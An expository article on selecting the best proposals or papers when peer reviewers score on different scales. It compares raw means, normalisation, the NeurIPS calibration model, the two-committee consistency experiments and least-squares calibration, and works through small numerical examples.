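# Selecting the best proposals when reviewers score on different scales

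## Why the average score can pick the wrong proposals

In peer review, researchers assess other researchers' work and advise a journal on what to publish, a conference on what to accept or a funder on what to fund. Funding agencies and large computer science conferences have a fixed number of places, so they want to choose the best k of n submissions. A few reviewers read and score each submission, and no reviewer can read more than a handful, so the organisers have to choose from a table of scores in which most cells are empty. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017) reports that the 2016 meeting of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference then called NIPS, had 2,425 papers and 3,242 reviewers, who wrote about four reviews each.

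A *selection rule* is a procedure that turns such a table into a choice of k submissions out of n. The simplest rule computes each submission's *raw mean*, the uncorrected average of its scores, and selects the k submissions with the highest means. Conference decisions usually rely on this rule, and researchers who propose a more sophisticated one first compare it with the raw mean. The weakness of the raw mean is that it treats a 7 from one reviewer as equal to a 7 from another.

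### Why reviewers' scores differ

Scores from different reviewers are not comparable because each reviewer has their own systematic way of turning quality into a number, called *miscalibration*. Some reviewers are lenient and some strict; some stay near the middle of the scale and others favour its ends. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, imagine one reviewer whose scores always fall between 0.6 and 1 and another whose scores never exceed 0.4. Any paper the lenient reviewer scores will then beat any paper the strict one scores, regardless of quality.

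*Noise* is the part of a score that varies unpredictably. A reviewer who gives a proposal a 6 on Monday might have given it a 5 on Friday, and even someone who knew that reviewer's habits perfectly could not predict which score it would get.

Reviewers also disagree about what matters. One who cares most about experimental results and one who cares most about novelty can agree on every fact about a paper, use the scale in the same way, and still give it different scores. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, estimated the effect of this at ICLR 2026, another large machine learning conference, where reviewers rated contribution, soundness and presentation alongside an overall score. They estimated how reviewers as a group turn the three ratings into an overall score, then compared each reviewer's overall score with the one this common formula would give. Under a simplified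 model of the process, nearly 16% of the decisions would change if every reviewer weighed the criteria alike. Correcting for strictness would not remove these differences, because they come from how reviewers weigh the criteria.

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) fits a model to the roughly 6,000 review scores from NeurIPS 2014, which Cortes and Lawrence chaired. The model splits each score into a quality that all reviewers of the paper share, a constant offset for the reviewer's strictness, and a remainder. The variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so the offsets account for about 9% of the variation and the remainder for nearly half. Cortes and Lawrence read the remainder as personal opinion, but it also includes noise and any reviewer habit more complicated than a constant offset. Even so, the estimate suggests that correcting for strictness alone may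 not help much.

### Shift, stretch and four proposals

The simplest description of miscalibration gives each reviewer two numbers:

score = a × quality + b

Here b is the *shift*, the points a reviewer adds to or takes from every score, and a is the *stretch*, a positive number giving the gap between the reviewer's scores for two submissions that differ by one point of quality. Most models add a noise term. *Least Square Calibration for Peer Reviews* (Tan, Bei and colleagues, 2021) adds it to the quality, as a × (quality + noise) + b, so that the reviewer slightly misjudges the paper and then applies the usual stretch and shift to that judgment. The formula ignores the fact that real scales have few levels (ICLR 2027 gave reviewers four), and the survey *Challenges, Experiments, and Computational Solutions in Peer Review* warns that real reviewers frequently violate assumptions this simple.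 The formula is still enough to show how the raw mean goes wrong.

Suppose a funder can pay for two of four proposals, numbered 1 to 4, whose true qualities are 8, 6, 5 and 4. Reviewer A reads proposals 2, 3 and 4 and gives each a score 2 points above its true quality. Reviewer B reads proposals 1, 2 and 3 and gives each a score of half its true quality plus 1.

| Proposal | True quality | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Raw mean |
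|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | – | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 3.5 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | – | 6 |

The funder pays for proposals 2 and 4. Proposal 1, the best, comes last because only the harsh reviewer scored it, and proposal 4, the worst, ties for first because only the generous reviewer scored it. B is the harsh reviewer despite a positive shift, because B halves a quality of 8 to 4 and then adds only 1. The scores contain no noise, and each reviewer ranked their three proposals correctly. *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (Ding, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point for the smallest possible case, two papers with one reviewer each, where choosing the paper with the higher score can be a mistake even without noise.

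The usual measure of such a failure is *top-k precision*, the share of the truly best k submissions that a rule selects. The funder got one of the best two, a precision of 50%, which is what picking two proposals at random would achieve on average. The two proposals chosen by the raw mean have an average quality of 5, which is lower than the 5.75 expected from a random pair.

### Clearer scales and more reviewers

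Reviewers can depart widely from a scale even when the instructions define its scores. At NIPS 2016, reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The instructions reserved a score of 3 or more for the top 30% of submissions, 4 or more for the top 3% and 5 for the top 0.1%, yet nearly 60% of the scores were 3 or higher. Shah and colleagues offer two explanations, an unusually strong set of papers or poor calibration. Strong papers would explain the result only if reviewers were comparing them with earlier years' submissions, since 60% of one year's submissions cannot all belong to its top 30%. The result does not show that reviewers differ from one another, and adding a point to every score would leave the same k submissions on top.

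The other obvious remedy is more reviews. If r reviewers score a submission, and their habits follow the formula above, then

raw mean = (average a) × quality + (average b) + (average noise),

where each average runs over the r reviewers of that submission. Independent noise cancels as r grows, and its typical size falls with the square root of r, so four times as many reviews halve it. The average stretch and the average shift do not fade away like that. They do their damage by differing from one submission to the next, and whether they differ depends on who reads what.

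If the same reviewers score every proposal, their different scales affect every average in the same way, and the order survives. Had A and B both read all four proposals, A would have given 10, 8, 7 and 6, and B would have given 5, 4, 3.5 and 3. The raw means would be 7.5, 6, 5.25 and 4.5, which is the correct order. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) notes that over 91% of the possible reviewer–proposal pairs at the Swiss National Science Foundation received a score, and that if all of them had, the funder would not need to worry about miscalibration. Even when both reviewers score everything, though, A's opinion counts twice as much as B's where they disagree about a proposal, because A's scores are spread twice as widely.

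A conference with thousands of papers cannot do this. The next best thing is to draw each paper's reviewers at random from one pool, so that every paper is equally likely to get harsh or generous ones. The error from reviewers' habits then shrinks with the square root of the number of reviews, as noise does, which is slow when each paper has three or four. *Calibration with confidence* (MacKay, Kenna and colleagues, 2015) simulated 15 assessors scoring 3,000 items out of 100. With two assessors per item, the raw mean missed the true value by about 10 points on average, and it took more than six per item to bring the error down to 6. A method that estimates each assessor's shift and subtracts it reached that error with two or three. The simulation favors this method, since the assessors differed only by a shift and noise, exactly as the method assumes. Their strictness also varied as much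 as the quality of the items did, whereas at NeurIPS 2014 the variance of the reviewers' offsets was less than a fifth of the variance in shared quality. Using the raw mean would therefore lose less accuracy at a conference like that one.

Without random assignment, extra reviewers may not help. If proposal 1 got twenty more reviewers with B's habits, and proposal 4 got twenty more with A's, the raw means would stay at 5 and 6. This could happen wherever specialists review specialists. In the NIPS 2015 assignments, Shah and colleagues found a cluster of reviewers, mostly in reinforcement learning, who shared few papers with everyone else. If the reviewers in such a cluster share a scoring habit, more reviews from inside it won't reveal that. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) audited 50,289 ICLR papers and found that acceptance rates ranged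 from 18.3% to 46.0% across 146 topics. It also found that a paper's topic helped predict its acceptance even after accounting for its score and year. These results suggest that reviewers in some areas are harsher, but they don't settle the question, because papers with equal scores may not be equally good.

Extra reviews also take a lot of time. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) simulates a conference with the size and reviewer disagreement of ICLR 2027, where papers had 3.09 reviews on average. When the simulated conference accepts the 32% of papers with the highest mean ratings, 58.5% of the accepted papers belong on the accepted list. Raising the average to 3.9 reviews increases this to 60.8%, but requires about 33,000 more reviews, or about fifty working years. A larger increase helps more. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov,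 Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) uses a simulation fitted to experiments at NeurIPS. In it, going from three reviews to eight raises the chance of acceptance from 74% to 90% for a paper ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%. Both simulations treat all disagreement between reviewers, including differences in strictness, as new random noise in each review, so they describe the favourable case in which reviewers' habits average out.

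### What a rule can promise

The remaining options are to correct the scores or to choose differently from the uncorrected ones. Both are difficult because each reviewer gives only a few scores. B's 5, 4 and 3.5 could come from a harsh reviewer who got decent proposals or a fair reviewer who got poor ones, and the funder can't tell which from B's scores alone. Every rule therefore has to make some assumption, and what the rule can guarantee depends on that assumption.

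The strongest guarantee is *exact recovery under stated conditions*, which Tan and colleagues prove for noiseless scores that follow the shift-and-stretch formula. If overlaps of at least two shared proposals link the reviewers into one group that covers every proposal, their method returns the true qualities up to one common shift and stretch, which is all a funder needs to find the top k. A and B meet the overlap condition because both scored proposals 2 and 3. The theorem doesn't apply to noisy scores. The method may still do well on them, but that has to be tested by experiment.

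A second promise is *good average performance if a model is true*. The designer writes down a probability model of proposals' qualities, reviewers' scoring habits and noise, then chooses the rule that does best on average under that model. Because the model can include plenty of noise, this promise covers far more realistic cases than exact recovery does. But the average is only as reliable as the model's probabilities, and Goldberg and colleagues point out that funders generally have no ground truth to check them against. They also prove that if the model is right, some *deterministic rule*, one that always makes the same choice from the same scores, does at least as well on average as any rule that chooses at random. That result bears on the partial lotteries some funders now run, in which they fund the strongest proposals outright and choose at random among those near the funding cutoff.

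A *worst-case guarantee* holds for every possibility in a stated set, without using probabilities. In Wang and Shah's work, the set contains every way of scoring in which better papers get higher scores, including ways that an adversary picks to defeat the rule. Covering so many possibilities weakens the guarantee. In the basic case, they prove only that a certain rule picks the better of two papers more often than a coin toss would, with no minimum margin. A smaller set allows a stronger guarantee, but the guarantee no longer applies if the truth lies outside the set. Goldberg and colleagues, for instance, start from a *quality interval* for each proposal, a range within which its quality is assumed to lie, and protect the funder against every ranking the intervals permit. If the intervals are too narrow, they may exclude the true ranking, and the guarantee would not cover it.

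These claims are hard to test on real decisions because true quality is almost never observed. Tan and colleagues remark that if it were, reviews would be unnecessary. The public data they could find also do not show which reviewer wrote which review, so nobody outside the conference can tell which reviewers have papers in common. Most tests therefore use simulated data. The researcher makes up the true qualities and the reviewers who distort them, then counts how many of the best submissions a rule selects.

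Simulation results depend heavily on how the reviewers are modelled. Tan and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers, with five papers per reviewer and room to accept 10%. Selecting by raw mean identified 40.0% of the true top 10% when scores had no noise and 39.2% when they did, so nearly all of its mistakes came from miscalibration. Their one test on real scores used homework that students at the University of Hamburg had graded for one another, with the teaching assistants' average grade as a proxy for true quality. There, selecting by raw mean identified 80.9% of the top half, compared with 50% expected by chance.

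Other measures of quality have their own problems. Citations are available for published papers, but Cortes and Lawrence found almost no correlation (0.05) between the review scores of papers accepted at NeurIPS 2014 and their citations seven years later. The scores could be a poor measure of quality, or citations could, or both. The two simulations by Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker define quality as whatever the reviewers of a paper have in common. This makes quality measurable, but it also counts any taste that all reviewers share as quality, whether or not it is right. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that both chose papers by the number of references would agree with each other and still be wrong.

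## Adjusting scores at two machine learning conferences

The obvious way to correct for differences in reviewers' strictness is to estimate each reviewer's strictness from their own scores and subtract it. Two machine learning conferences tried this and reached different conclusions. The chairs of the 2012 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) found that it made their results worse. NeurIPS had by then used a more cautious version for a decade. In 2014, NeurIPS also sent some papers to two separate committees, which shows how much the committees still disagreed when they had corrected scores.

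### Subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread

The crudest correction compares each score with the reviewer's own average:

adjusted score = score − reviewer's mean score

A paper's result is then the average of its adjusted scores. This removes any shift, because a reviewer who adds 2 points to every score also has a mean that is 2 points higher. It does nothing about stretch, so a second version also divides by the spread of the reviewer's scores, usually the standard deviation:

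adjusted score = (score − reviewer's mean score) / reviewer's standard deviation

Both versions put the four proposals in the example in their true order. Subtracting each reviewer's average turns reviewer A's scores of 8, 7 and 6 into 1, 0 and −1, and reviewer B's 5, 4 and 3.5 into 0.83, −0.17 and −0.67. The averages for proposals 1 to 4 are then 0.83, 0.42, −0.33 and −1. Dividing by the spread as well changes the numbers a little but not the order. The correction works here because A and B differ far more in their scoring habits than in the quality of the proposals they read.

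Suppose two reviewers, C and D, report true quality exactly, but C happens to receive papers of quality 8, 7 and 6, and D receives papers of quality 4, 3 and 2. Subtracting each reviewer's mean turns both sets of scores into 1, 0 and −1, so a conference with two places would accept the 8 and the 4 instead of the 8 and the 7. Dividing by the spread can't help, because both sets have the same spread.

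John Langford, one of the programme chairs of ICML 2012, wrote that the chairs had tried reviewer normalisation and found it "significantly harmful". Langford explained that the quality of the papers a reviewer receives varies much more than reviewers' tendencies do, and each reviewer has too few papers for the difference to even out. Ding and colleagues quote his verdict as a warning about estimating reviewers' habits from a handful of reviews. Langford gave no figures and did not say which formula the chairs had tried.

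At that conference, a small error in adjusting scores could greatly change a paper's chance of acceptance. Most papers had three reviews on a four-level scale, from 1 (strong reject) to 4 (strong accept). About 8% of the papers that averaged 2.33 were accepted, compared with about 48% of those that averaged 2.67. Raising one of a paper's three scores by one point moves its average from 2.33 to 2.67.

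The variances that Cortes and Lawrence estimated for NeurIPS 2014 (1.28 for shared quality, 0.24 for reviewers' strictness, 1.27 for the remainder) quantify Langford's explanation. Up to a constant factor, subtracting a reviewer's mean is the same as comparing each score with the average of that reviewer's other scores. For a reviewer with four papers, that average covers three scores. If papers are assigned at random, differences in the papers' quality and in the reviewer's reactions to them give the average a variance of (1.28 + 1.27) / 3 = 0.85. The strictness that the subtraction removes has a variance of only 0.24, so the correction adds more than three times as much error as it removes. It would start to reduce error only for reviewers with about a dozen papers each.

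By contrast, normalising helped in a simulation by Ding and colleagues with 100 papers and 100 reviewers, each randomly assigned three papers. Subtracting each reviewer's mean and dividing by the spread put clearly fewer pairs of papers in the wrong order than the raw mean did. This is probably because the simulated reviewers differ enormously in how much they stretch differences in quality. Their stretch factors come from an exponential distribution with mean 1, so about a fifth of them squeeze a one-point difference into less than a quarter of a point, while one in twenty stretches it to more than 3 points. Whether normalising helps depends on how large the differences between reviewers' scales are compared with the luck in which papers each reviewer gets, and the only evidence on that from a real conference is unfavourable.

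### A correction that holds back

The NeurIPS method began with John Platt, who in 2002 was an area chair, a senior reviewer who oversees a group of papers and recommends decisions on them. Lawrence tells its history and sets out the 2014 version in *reviewer calibration for nips* (2014). Platt and Chris Burges wrote up the original in 2012, and the 2013 chairs, Zoubin Ghahramani and Max Welling, turned it into a probability model with Hong Ge. Cortes and Lawrence started from scratch in 2014 and arrived at practically the same model:

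score = paper quality + reviewer offset + remainder

The offset is the reviewer's shift. There is no stretch in this model, though the least-squares method in the next section fits both.

With about 1,700 papers and 1,500 reviewers, this leaves more than 3,000 unknown qualities and offsets to work out from some 6,000 scores, and some reviewers had written only one review. Cortes and Lawrence therefore assumed that the qualities, offsets and remainders each follow a normal distribution, with the offsets and remainders centred on zero. The scores then only have to determine four numbers, the mean quality and the three variances. Given those, the best estimates of the individual qualities and offsets are the ones that minimise

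sum of (score − quality − offset)² + (1.27 / 0.24) × sum of offset² + (1.27 / 1.28) × sum of (quality − mean quality)²

The first term rewards a close fit to the scores. The second penalizes offsets, so an estimate moves away from zero only as far as the scores support. The third similarly penalizes qualities that lie far from the mean. Because strictness varied little in 2014, the penalty on offsets is about five times as strong as the penalty on qualities.

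The effect is easiest to see for reviewers who share no papers with anyone else. Write Vq, Vo and Vr for the variances of quality, offset and remainder, and n for the number of papers the reviewer reads. Then

estimated offset = w × (reviewer's mean score − conference mean)

w = Vo / (Vo + (Vq + Vr) / n)

The crude correction subtracts the reviewer's whole mean, which amounts to setting w to 1. With three papers and the 2014 variances, w is 0.22. Reviewers C and D have mean scores of 7 and 3, each 2 points from the overall mean of 5, so the model estimates that C is 0.44 points generous and D is 0.44 points strict.

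| Reviewer | Score (equal to true quality) | After subtracting the mean | After subtracting the shrunken offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 8 | 1 | 7.56 |
| C | 7 | 0 | 6.56 |
| C | 6 | −1 | 5.56 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 4.44 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 3.44 |
| D | 2 | −1 | 2.44 |

The two sets of papers move slightly closer together, but their order doesn't change. When other reviewers have also scored the papers, their scores help to distinguish a strict reviewer from a weak batch, and w goes up. For a reviewer with four papers, w rises from 0.27 when nobody else has read them to 0.43 when the papers' qualities are known exactly. Even then, the model removes less than half of the reviewer's apparent strictness.

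This caution makes the model correct too little when reviewers really do differ a lot. A scored the two proposals they both read 4 and 3.5 points higher than B did, yet the model with the 2014 variances estimates their offsets at only +0.51 and −0.52. The adjusted means of proposals 1 to 4 are 5.52, 6.00, 5.25 and 5.49, so the funder correctly picks proposals 1 and 2, but proposal 1 beats proposal 4 by only 0.03. A funder whose reviewers usually differed this much would estimate a larger offset variance from its own data, and the model would then correct more.

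### How NeurIPS used the corrected scores

Area chairs at the 2014 conference saw the original scores and the model's calibrated scores side by side and used both in making decisions. *Thursday 28th August* (2014), a post on Lawrence's blog from the decision period, describes lists, updated daily, that showed each paper's reviewers, original and calibrated scores, and probability of acceptance.

To estimate that probability, Lawrence drew 1,000 complete sets of corrected scores from the model's distribution of plausible scores, ranked the papers in each set, accepted the top ones, and counted how often each paper got in. Papers accepted in 10% to 90% of the sets formed a grey area that the chairs expected to debate most.

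The name "probability of acceptance" is misleading because the calculation accounts only for uncertainty about how strict the reviewers were. A corrected score is the actual score minus the offset. The actual score is known, so only the offset varies between draws, and the reviewers' opinions stay fixed. With three reviews per paper, uncertainty about strictness can move a paper's average by a standard deviation of at most 0.28 points, while replacing the three reviewers with three others would move it by about 0.7. A paper with a 95% probability on the list could easily have been rejected with a different set of reviewers.

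The size of the remainder explains that gap, and it led Cortes and Lawrence to conclude in 2021 that half of the variation in scores was subjective. They warn against trying to remove the subjective element from reviewing. It is also hard to predict which scores are more subjective. NeurIPS reviewers state how confident they are, but when the 2013 chairs added confidence to the model, it did not get better at predicting scores they had held back.

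### Sending the same papers to two committees

The 2014 chairs chose 170 papers, about 10% of submissions, for review by two committees. They split the reviewers largely at random, with some adjustments by hand so that both committees had experts in every area. Four papers dropped out. Of the other 166, one committee accepted 43 and the other 44, with only 22 accepted by both. The committees disagreed on 43 papers (25.9%), and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Area chairs had calibrated scores that year.

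Lawrence also checked whether calibration brought the two committees' scores closer together. The correlation between their average scores was 0.544 before the correction and 0.546 after it. With three reviewers per committee, the model's variances imply that removing every offset perfectly would raise the correlation only from 0.72 to 0.75.

NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when submissions had grown more than fivefold. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. They assigned two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers to a random 10% of papers, then randomly divided the chairs and reviewers between two copies of each paper. The committees did not know about the experiment, though the papers' authors did. Of the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews came out, the committees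 disagreed on 203, or 23.0%. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same overall rate, would have disagreed on 35.1%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 50% | 50.6% |

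The 23.0% disagreement rate may be a little low because it includes 118 papers as agreements even though their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%. But some authors focused on answering the reviews of whichever copy looked more likely to be accepted, which may have made the two committees' decisions differ more.

Much of the disagreement concerned papers near the threshold. Beygelzimer and colleagues surveyed the senior reviewers who had handled the disputed papers. In 48% of the answers, the reviewer said the paper was borderline and could have gone either way, and in 45% the reviewer stood by their own committee's decision. Area chairs had noted which decisions could go up or down, and counting these marginal cases as agreements lowers the disagreement rate to 16.0%. But on 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous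 and reached opposite decisions. Being more selective would not have reduced the disagreement. If the conference had accepted only the papers that one committee chose for a talk or a spotlight, the other committee would have left out 88.8% of them.

These two experiments are the only direct measurements, and they take a lot of resources to run. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, tries to calculate the same number from public data on 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025. Huang estimates that between 38% and 58% of the variation in scores, depending on the year, is shared by reviewers of the same paper, then simulates two committees per paper and turns their scores into decisions with a formula fitted to past decisions. The simulated committees disagree on 20–25% of papers, with no robust trend over the nine years. The data do not link reviews by the same person, so the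 method counts differences in reviewers' strictness as noise.

Huang's method is somewhat optimistic. With four reviewers per paper, it estimates 21.9% for NeurIPS 2021, while the actual figure was 26.6% among papers that reached a decision. Huang attributes the gap to the public scores being from after the discussion, when a paper's reviewers have read each other's reviews and moved closer together. The model counts that convergence as shared quality. In the ICLR 2020 data, for example, reviewers gave identical scores to 23.7% of papers, while the model predicts about 19%. This convergence may also explain why the NeurIPS 2014 variances imply a correlation of 0.72 between committees when the actual correlation was 0.54. If so, more than half of a reviewer's first opinion is subjective.

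### Harsh areas and harsh reviewers

Adjusting scores cannot reveal a scoring habit shared by a closed group of specialists, and neither can extra reviews from inside the group. Suppose the reviewers in one research area read only that area's papers, and the area's scores average a point below the rest of the conference. In an additive model, raising the quality of all the area's papers by a point and lowering the offsets of all its reviewers by a point leaves every predicted score unchanged.

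The model still produces an estimate, but it comes from the model's assumptions. With three reviews per paper, four papers per reviewer and the 2014 variances, the model attributes about 0.16 of the missing point to the reviewers and leaves the other 0.84 in the papers' scores. If the reviewers really are a point harsher, papers in their area keep most of the disadvantage.

It is hard to measure how much scoring differs between research areas. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* sorts ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 into 219 topics and compares papers with nearly the same mean score. ICLR accepted 29.6% of the papers with mean scores within 0.125 of 5.0. The average acceptance rate for these papers was 52.6% in the five topics with the highest rates and 6.6% in the five with the lowest.

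That comparison exaggerates the typical difference. It is between the extremes of 55 topics with around 80 papers each, so luck widens the gap. It also pools six years in which the meaning of a score changed. Between 2024 and 2026, the score at which a paper had an even chance of acceptance fell by 0.33 to 1.09 points, depending on the area, so a topic with most of its papers in 2026 will look favoured.

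In 2026, the median gap in acceptance rate between two topics at a score of about 5.0 was 6.18 percentage points. Two topics with 80 papers each and the same true acceptance rate of 30% would typically differ by about 5 points through chance. The effect of topic on acceptance remains significant in a stricter test that allows each year its own relationship between score and acceptance (p = 0.028), so there is probably some real drift, but it may be small for most pairs of topics.

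Where the drift is real, its cause is unclear. Area chairs may be compensating for reviewers they know to be harsh, or they may be using information that the scores leave out. Compensation alone does not explain why the 20 topics with the lowest acceptance rates had lower average scores than the 20 with the highest (4.49 against 5.11) and also had fewer papers accepted at equal scores. Some of this pattern is expected, because the topics were grouped by acceptance rate. The proposed remedies are to publish acceptance rates by topic and score, and to write down each area's criteria.

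### What a corrected decision gives away

When each person writes few reviews, one promising solution is to learn reviewers' habits from other conferences where they have reviewed. In the simulation by Ding and colleagues, a conference that knew every reviewer's shift and stretch reduced its ranking error several times more than normalisation did. It subtracted each reviewer's shift and gave more weight to reviewers with a large stretch, because differences between papers stand out more clearly from the noise in their scores.

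But using this knowledge can reveal who wrote a review. Many conferences publish scores and decisions but keep reviewers' names secret. Suppose a paper has one lukewarm review, and an outsider knows it came from either X, who is strict, or Y, who isn't. If the conference accepts the paper, the outsider can conclude that X wrote the review.

Ding and colleagues analyse the smallest version of the problem, with two papers, two reviewers, one review each and one place. The outsider knows how each reviewer scores, both scores, the decision and the rule the conference uses. Suppose reviewer A gives a paper its quality plus 2, reviewer B gives half its quality plus 1, and the scores are 6 and 5. If A gave the 6, the papers' qualities are 4 and 8, and the second paper should win. If B gave the 6, they are 10 and 3, and the first should win. A conference that always picks the better paper therefore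 reveals who reviewed which paper. With scores of 6 and 2, the first paper would win either way, and the outsider would learn nothing new from the decision.

In the revealing cases, the conference can protect its reviewers by sometimes deciding as though they had swapped papers. Ding and colleagues prove that, without noise in the scores, the outsider's best guess is then wrong as often as the conference picks the worse paper. This holds until the outsider does no better than by looking at the scores alone, after which further mistakes by the conference add no secrecy. With noise, the conference makes some mistakes even if it gives up secrecy entirely, and more secrecy again requires more mistakes.

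A real conference has several reviewers per paper and area chairs who use their own judgment, so a single decision probably reveals much less than it does in this model. The proofs do not cover that case. Ding and colleagues also leave open how a conference could estimate reviewers' habits from past years without revealing who reviewed what in those years.

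## Calibrating reviewers through the papers they share

A reviewer's low average score could come from strictness or from a weak batch of papers, and papers that two reviewers both score can help distinguish the two. A paper's quality is the same for both reviewers, so a steady gap between their scores must come from their scales. The 2014 NeurIPS model already used shared papers this way, but it fitted only a shift for each reviewer and kept that shift close to zero. *Least square calibration*, the method of Tan and colleagues, also fits a stretch, and it estimates reviewers' scales only from the papers they share.

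### The four proposals again

In the example from the first section, reviewer A gave proposals 2, 3 and 4 scores of 8, 7 and 6, and reviewer B gave proposals 1, 2 and 3 scores of 5, 4 and 3.5. Both scored proposals 2 and 3, which differ by one point on A's scale and half a point on B's, so one of B's points is worth two of A's. B scored proposal 1 one point above proposal 2, so A would have given it 8 + 2 × 1 = 10. On A's scale the four proposals score 10, 8, 7 and 6, and the funder correctly pays for proposals 1 and 2.

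The recovered numbers are all 2 points above the true qualities of 8, 6, 5 and 4. A's shift can't be determined from the scores, since adding 2 to every quality while subtracting 2 from A's shift and 1 from B's leaves the table unchanged. This doesn't affect the choice of the top k, because every proposal is raised by the same amount.

Now suppose B never read proposal 2. Only proposal 3 links the reviewers, with a 7 from A and a 3.5 from B. This shows that those two scores match, but not how many points on A's scale one point on B's is worth. Call that number r, which is A's stretch divided by B's. Proposal 1 is then worth 7 + 1.5r on A's scale, against 8 for proposal 2, so it is better only if r is greater than 2/3. The scores don't determine r. Its true value is 2, which makes proposal 1 worth 10, but an r of 1/2 makes it worth 7.75 and fits the scores just as well. A funder with one grant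 therefore can't tell which proposal should get it. Because r is positive, though, proposal 1 is worth more than 7 and beats proposals 3 and 4, so a funder with two grants can still correctly choose proposals 1 and 2.

If we assume that all reviewers have the same stretch, r is 1 and proposal 1 is worth 8.5. MacKay and colleagues make this assumption, following a model that the statistician R. A. Fisher used for trials of crop treatments. They show that one shared paper per link is then enough. If a chain of reviewers and papers connects everyone, the best-fitting offsets are unique once their average is set to zero. If the chain breaks, we can't tell from the scores how the two sides compare, as with the closed group of specialists in the previous section. When stretches can differ, a second shared paper is necessary.

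### Fitting all the reviewers at once

With thousands of noisy scores, no set of scales fits exactly, and the organisers have to look for the best fit. In 2011, Roos, Rothe and Scheuermann, in *How to Calibrate the Scores of Biased Reviewers by Quadratic Programming*, started from the same formula as Tan and colleagues, with the noise inside the bracket:

score = a × (quality + noise) + b

Dividing by a turns this into

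noise = p × score − q − quality, where p = 1/a and q = b/a

The score is known, and the three unknowns p, q and quality are no longer multiplied together. Roos and colleagues choose the values that minimise the sum of the squared noise terms over all reviews. If the noise is normally distributed with the same spread for every reviewer, these values also make the observed scores most likely. Minimising a sum of squares under linear constraints is a *quadratic programme*, which computers solve quickly.

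Setting every p, q and quality to zero would reduce the sum to zero, so Roos and colleagues require the values of p to average 1. They also fix one reviewer's q at zero to remove the common shift.

They illustrate the result with nine invented papers and five reviewers, each of whom ranks their assigned papers correctly. Choosing three papers by raw mean selects the best, second best and fourth best, while the quadratic programme recovers the correct order of all nine. On real scores, they could show only how much the selection changes. A 2010 workshop with 21 reviewers accepted 40 of 57 submissions. The programme would have replaced two of the 40, but nobody knows whether the replacements were better.

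The other forerunner of least square calibration is the Bayesian model that Hong Ge, Max Welling and Zoubin Ghahramani built for NeurIPS 2013. It is nearly the same as the 2014 model in the previous section, so it has no stretch term and corrects only partly for offsets. It outputs each paper's probability of acceptance, and Tan and colleagues point out that these probabilities give little information about how papers well below the threshold compare.

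Least square calibration keeps the sum of squares from Roos and colleagues and allows scales of other shapes:

minimise the sum of (perception error)²

subject to score = f(quality + perception error) for every review

Here f is the reviewer's own scoring function, which must be increasing and belong to a class the organisers choose in advance. Searching over these functions is manageable because only their values at the papers the reviewer has read matter. For each reviewer, we can sort the papers from lowest to highest score and, for each neighbouring pair, divide the gap in perceived quality (quality plus error) by the gap in score. Each assumption about f is then a condition on these ratios.

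| Assumed scoring function | Condition on the reviewer's ratios, from low scores to high |
|---|---|
| Linear (shift and stretch) | All equal |
| Increasing, any shape | Positive, otherwise free |
| Convex (spreads out the good papers more) | Never rise |
| Concave (spreads out the weak papers more) | Never fall |

Tan and colleagues print the convex condition with its inequality reversed, which would describe a concave function. The conditions can also differ between reviewers, so a conference that knows some long-serving reviewers well can assume more about them than about newcomers.

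Like the older programme, this one needs a constraint to stop all the qualities from shrinking to a single point. Tan and colleagues set a ceiling C on every reviewer's stretch, which means that no ratio can be smaller than 1/C. The value of C doesn't affect the ranking, since doubling it halves all the recovered gaps. The ceiling applies to each reviewer separately, whereas Roos and colleagues constrain only the average. Their programme can therefore give a reviewer with awkward scores a p of nearly zero, which discards that reviewer's opinion, or even a negative p, which reverses it.

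With the noise inside the function, a solver handles 1,000 papers in seconds. If reviewers instead perceived quality perfectly and the noise entered afterwards, as score = f(quality) + noise, finding the best increasing functions would be a version of *matrix seriation*, which is computationally intractable. This choice is mathematically convenient, but real scores contain noise of both kinds. Rounding, for example, happens after the reviewer has formed a judgment. Tan and colleagues also assume that a reviewer never gives two papers the same score, which is impossible for someone with five papers and a four-level scale.

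### How much overlap is enough

For linear scales without noise, Tan and colleagues prove exactly which assignments of papers to reviewers guarantee recovery. Their test is a merging procedure:

1. Put each reviewer in a group of their own. A group covers all the papers that its members have scored.
2. Find two groups that cover at least two of the same papers, and merge them.
3. Repeat until no two groups share two papers.

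If one group ends up covering every paper, every solution of the programme gives the true qualities, up to one common shift and stretch. If no group does, the programme also has a wrong solution for some qualities and scores.

The procedure is more powerful than comparing reviewers pair by pair because it compares whole groups. Suppose a third reviewer, C, reads proposals 1 and 4 and a new proposal 5, and scores them 9, 7 and 8.5. C shares only proposal 1 with B and only proposal 4 with A. But A and B have already merged, and their scores on A's scale are 10 for proposal 1 and 6 for proposal 4. C's 2-point gap between these proposals therefore corresponds to 4 points on A's scale, so proposal 5 gets 6 + 2 × 1.5 = 9 and replaces proposal 2 in the funder's top two.

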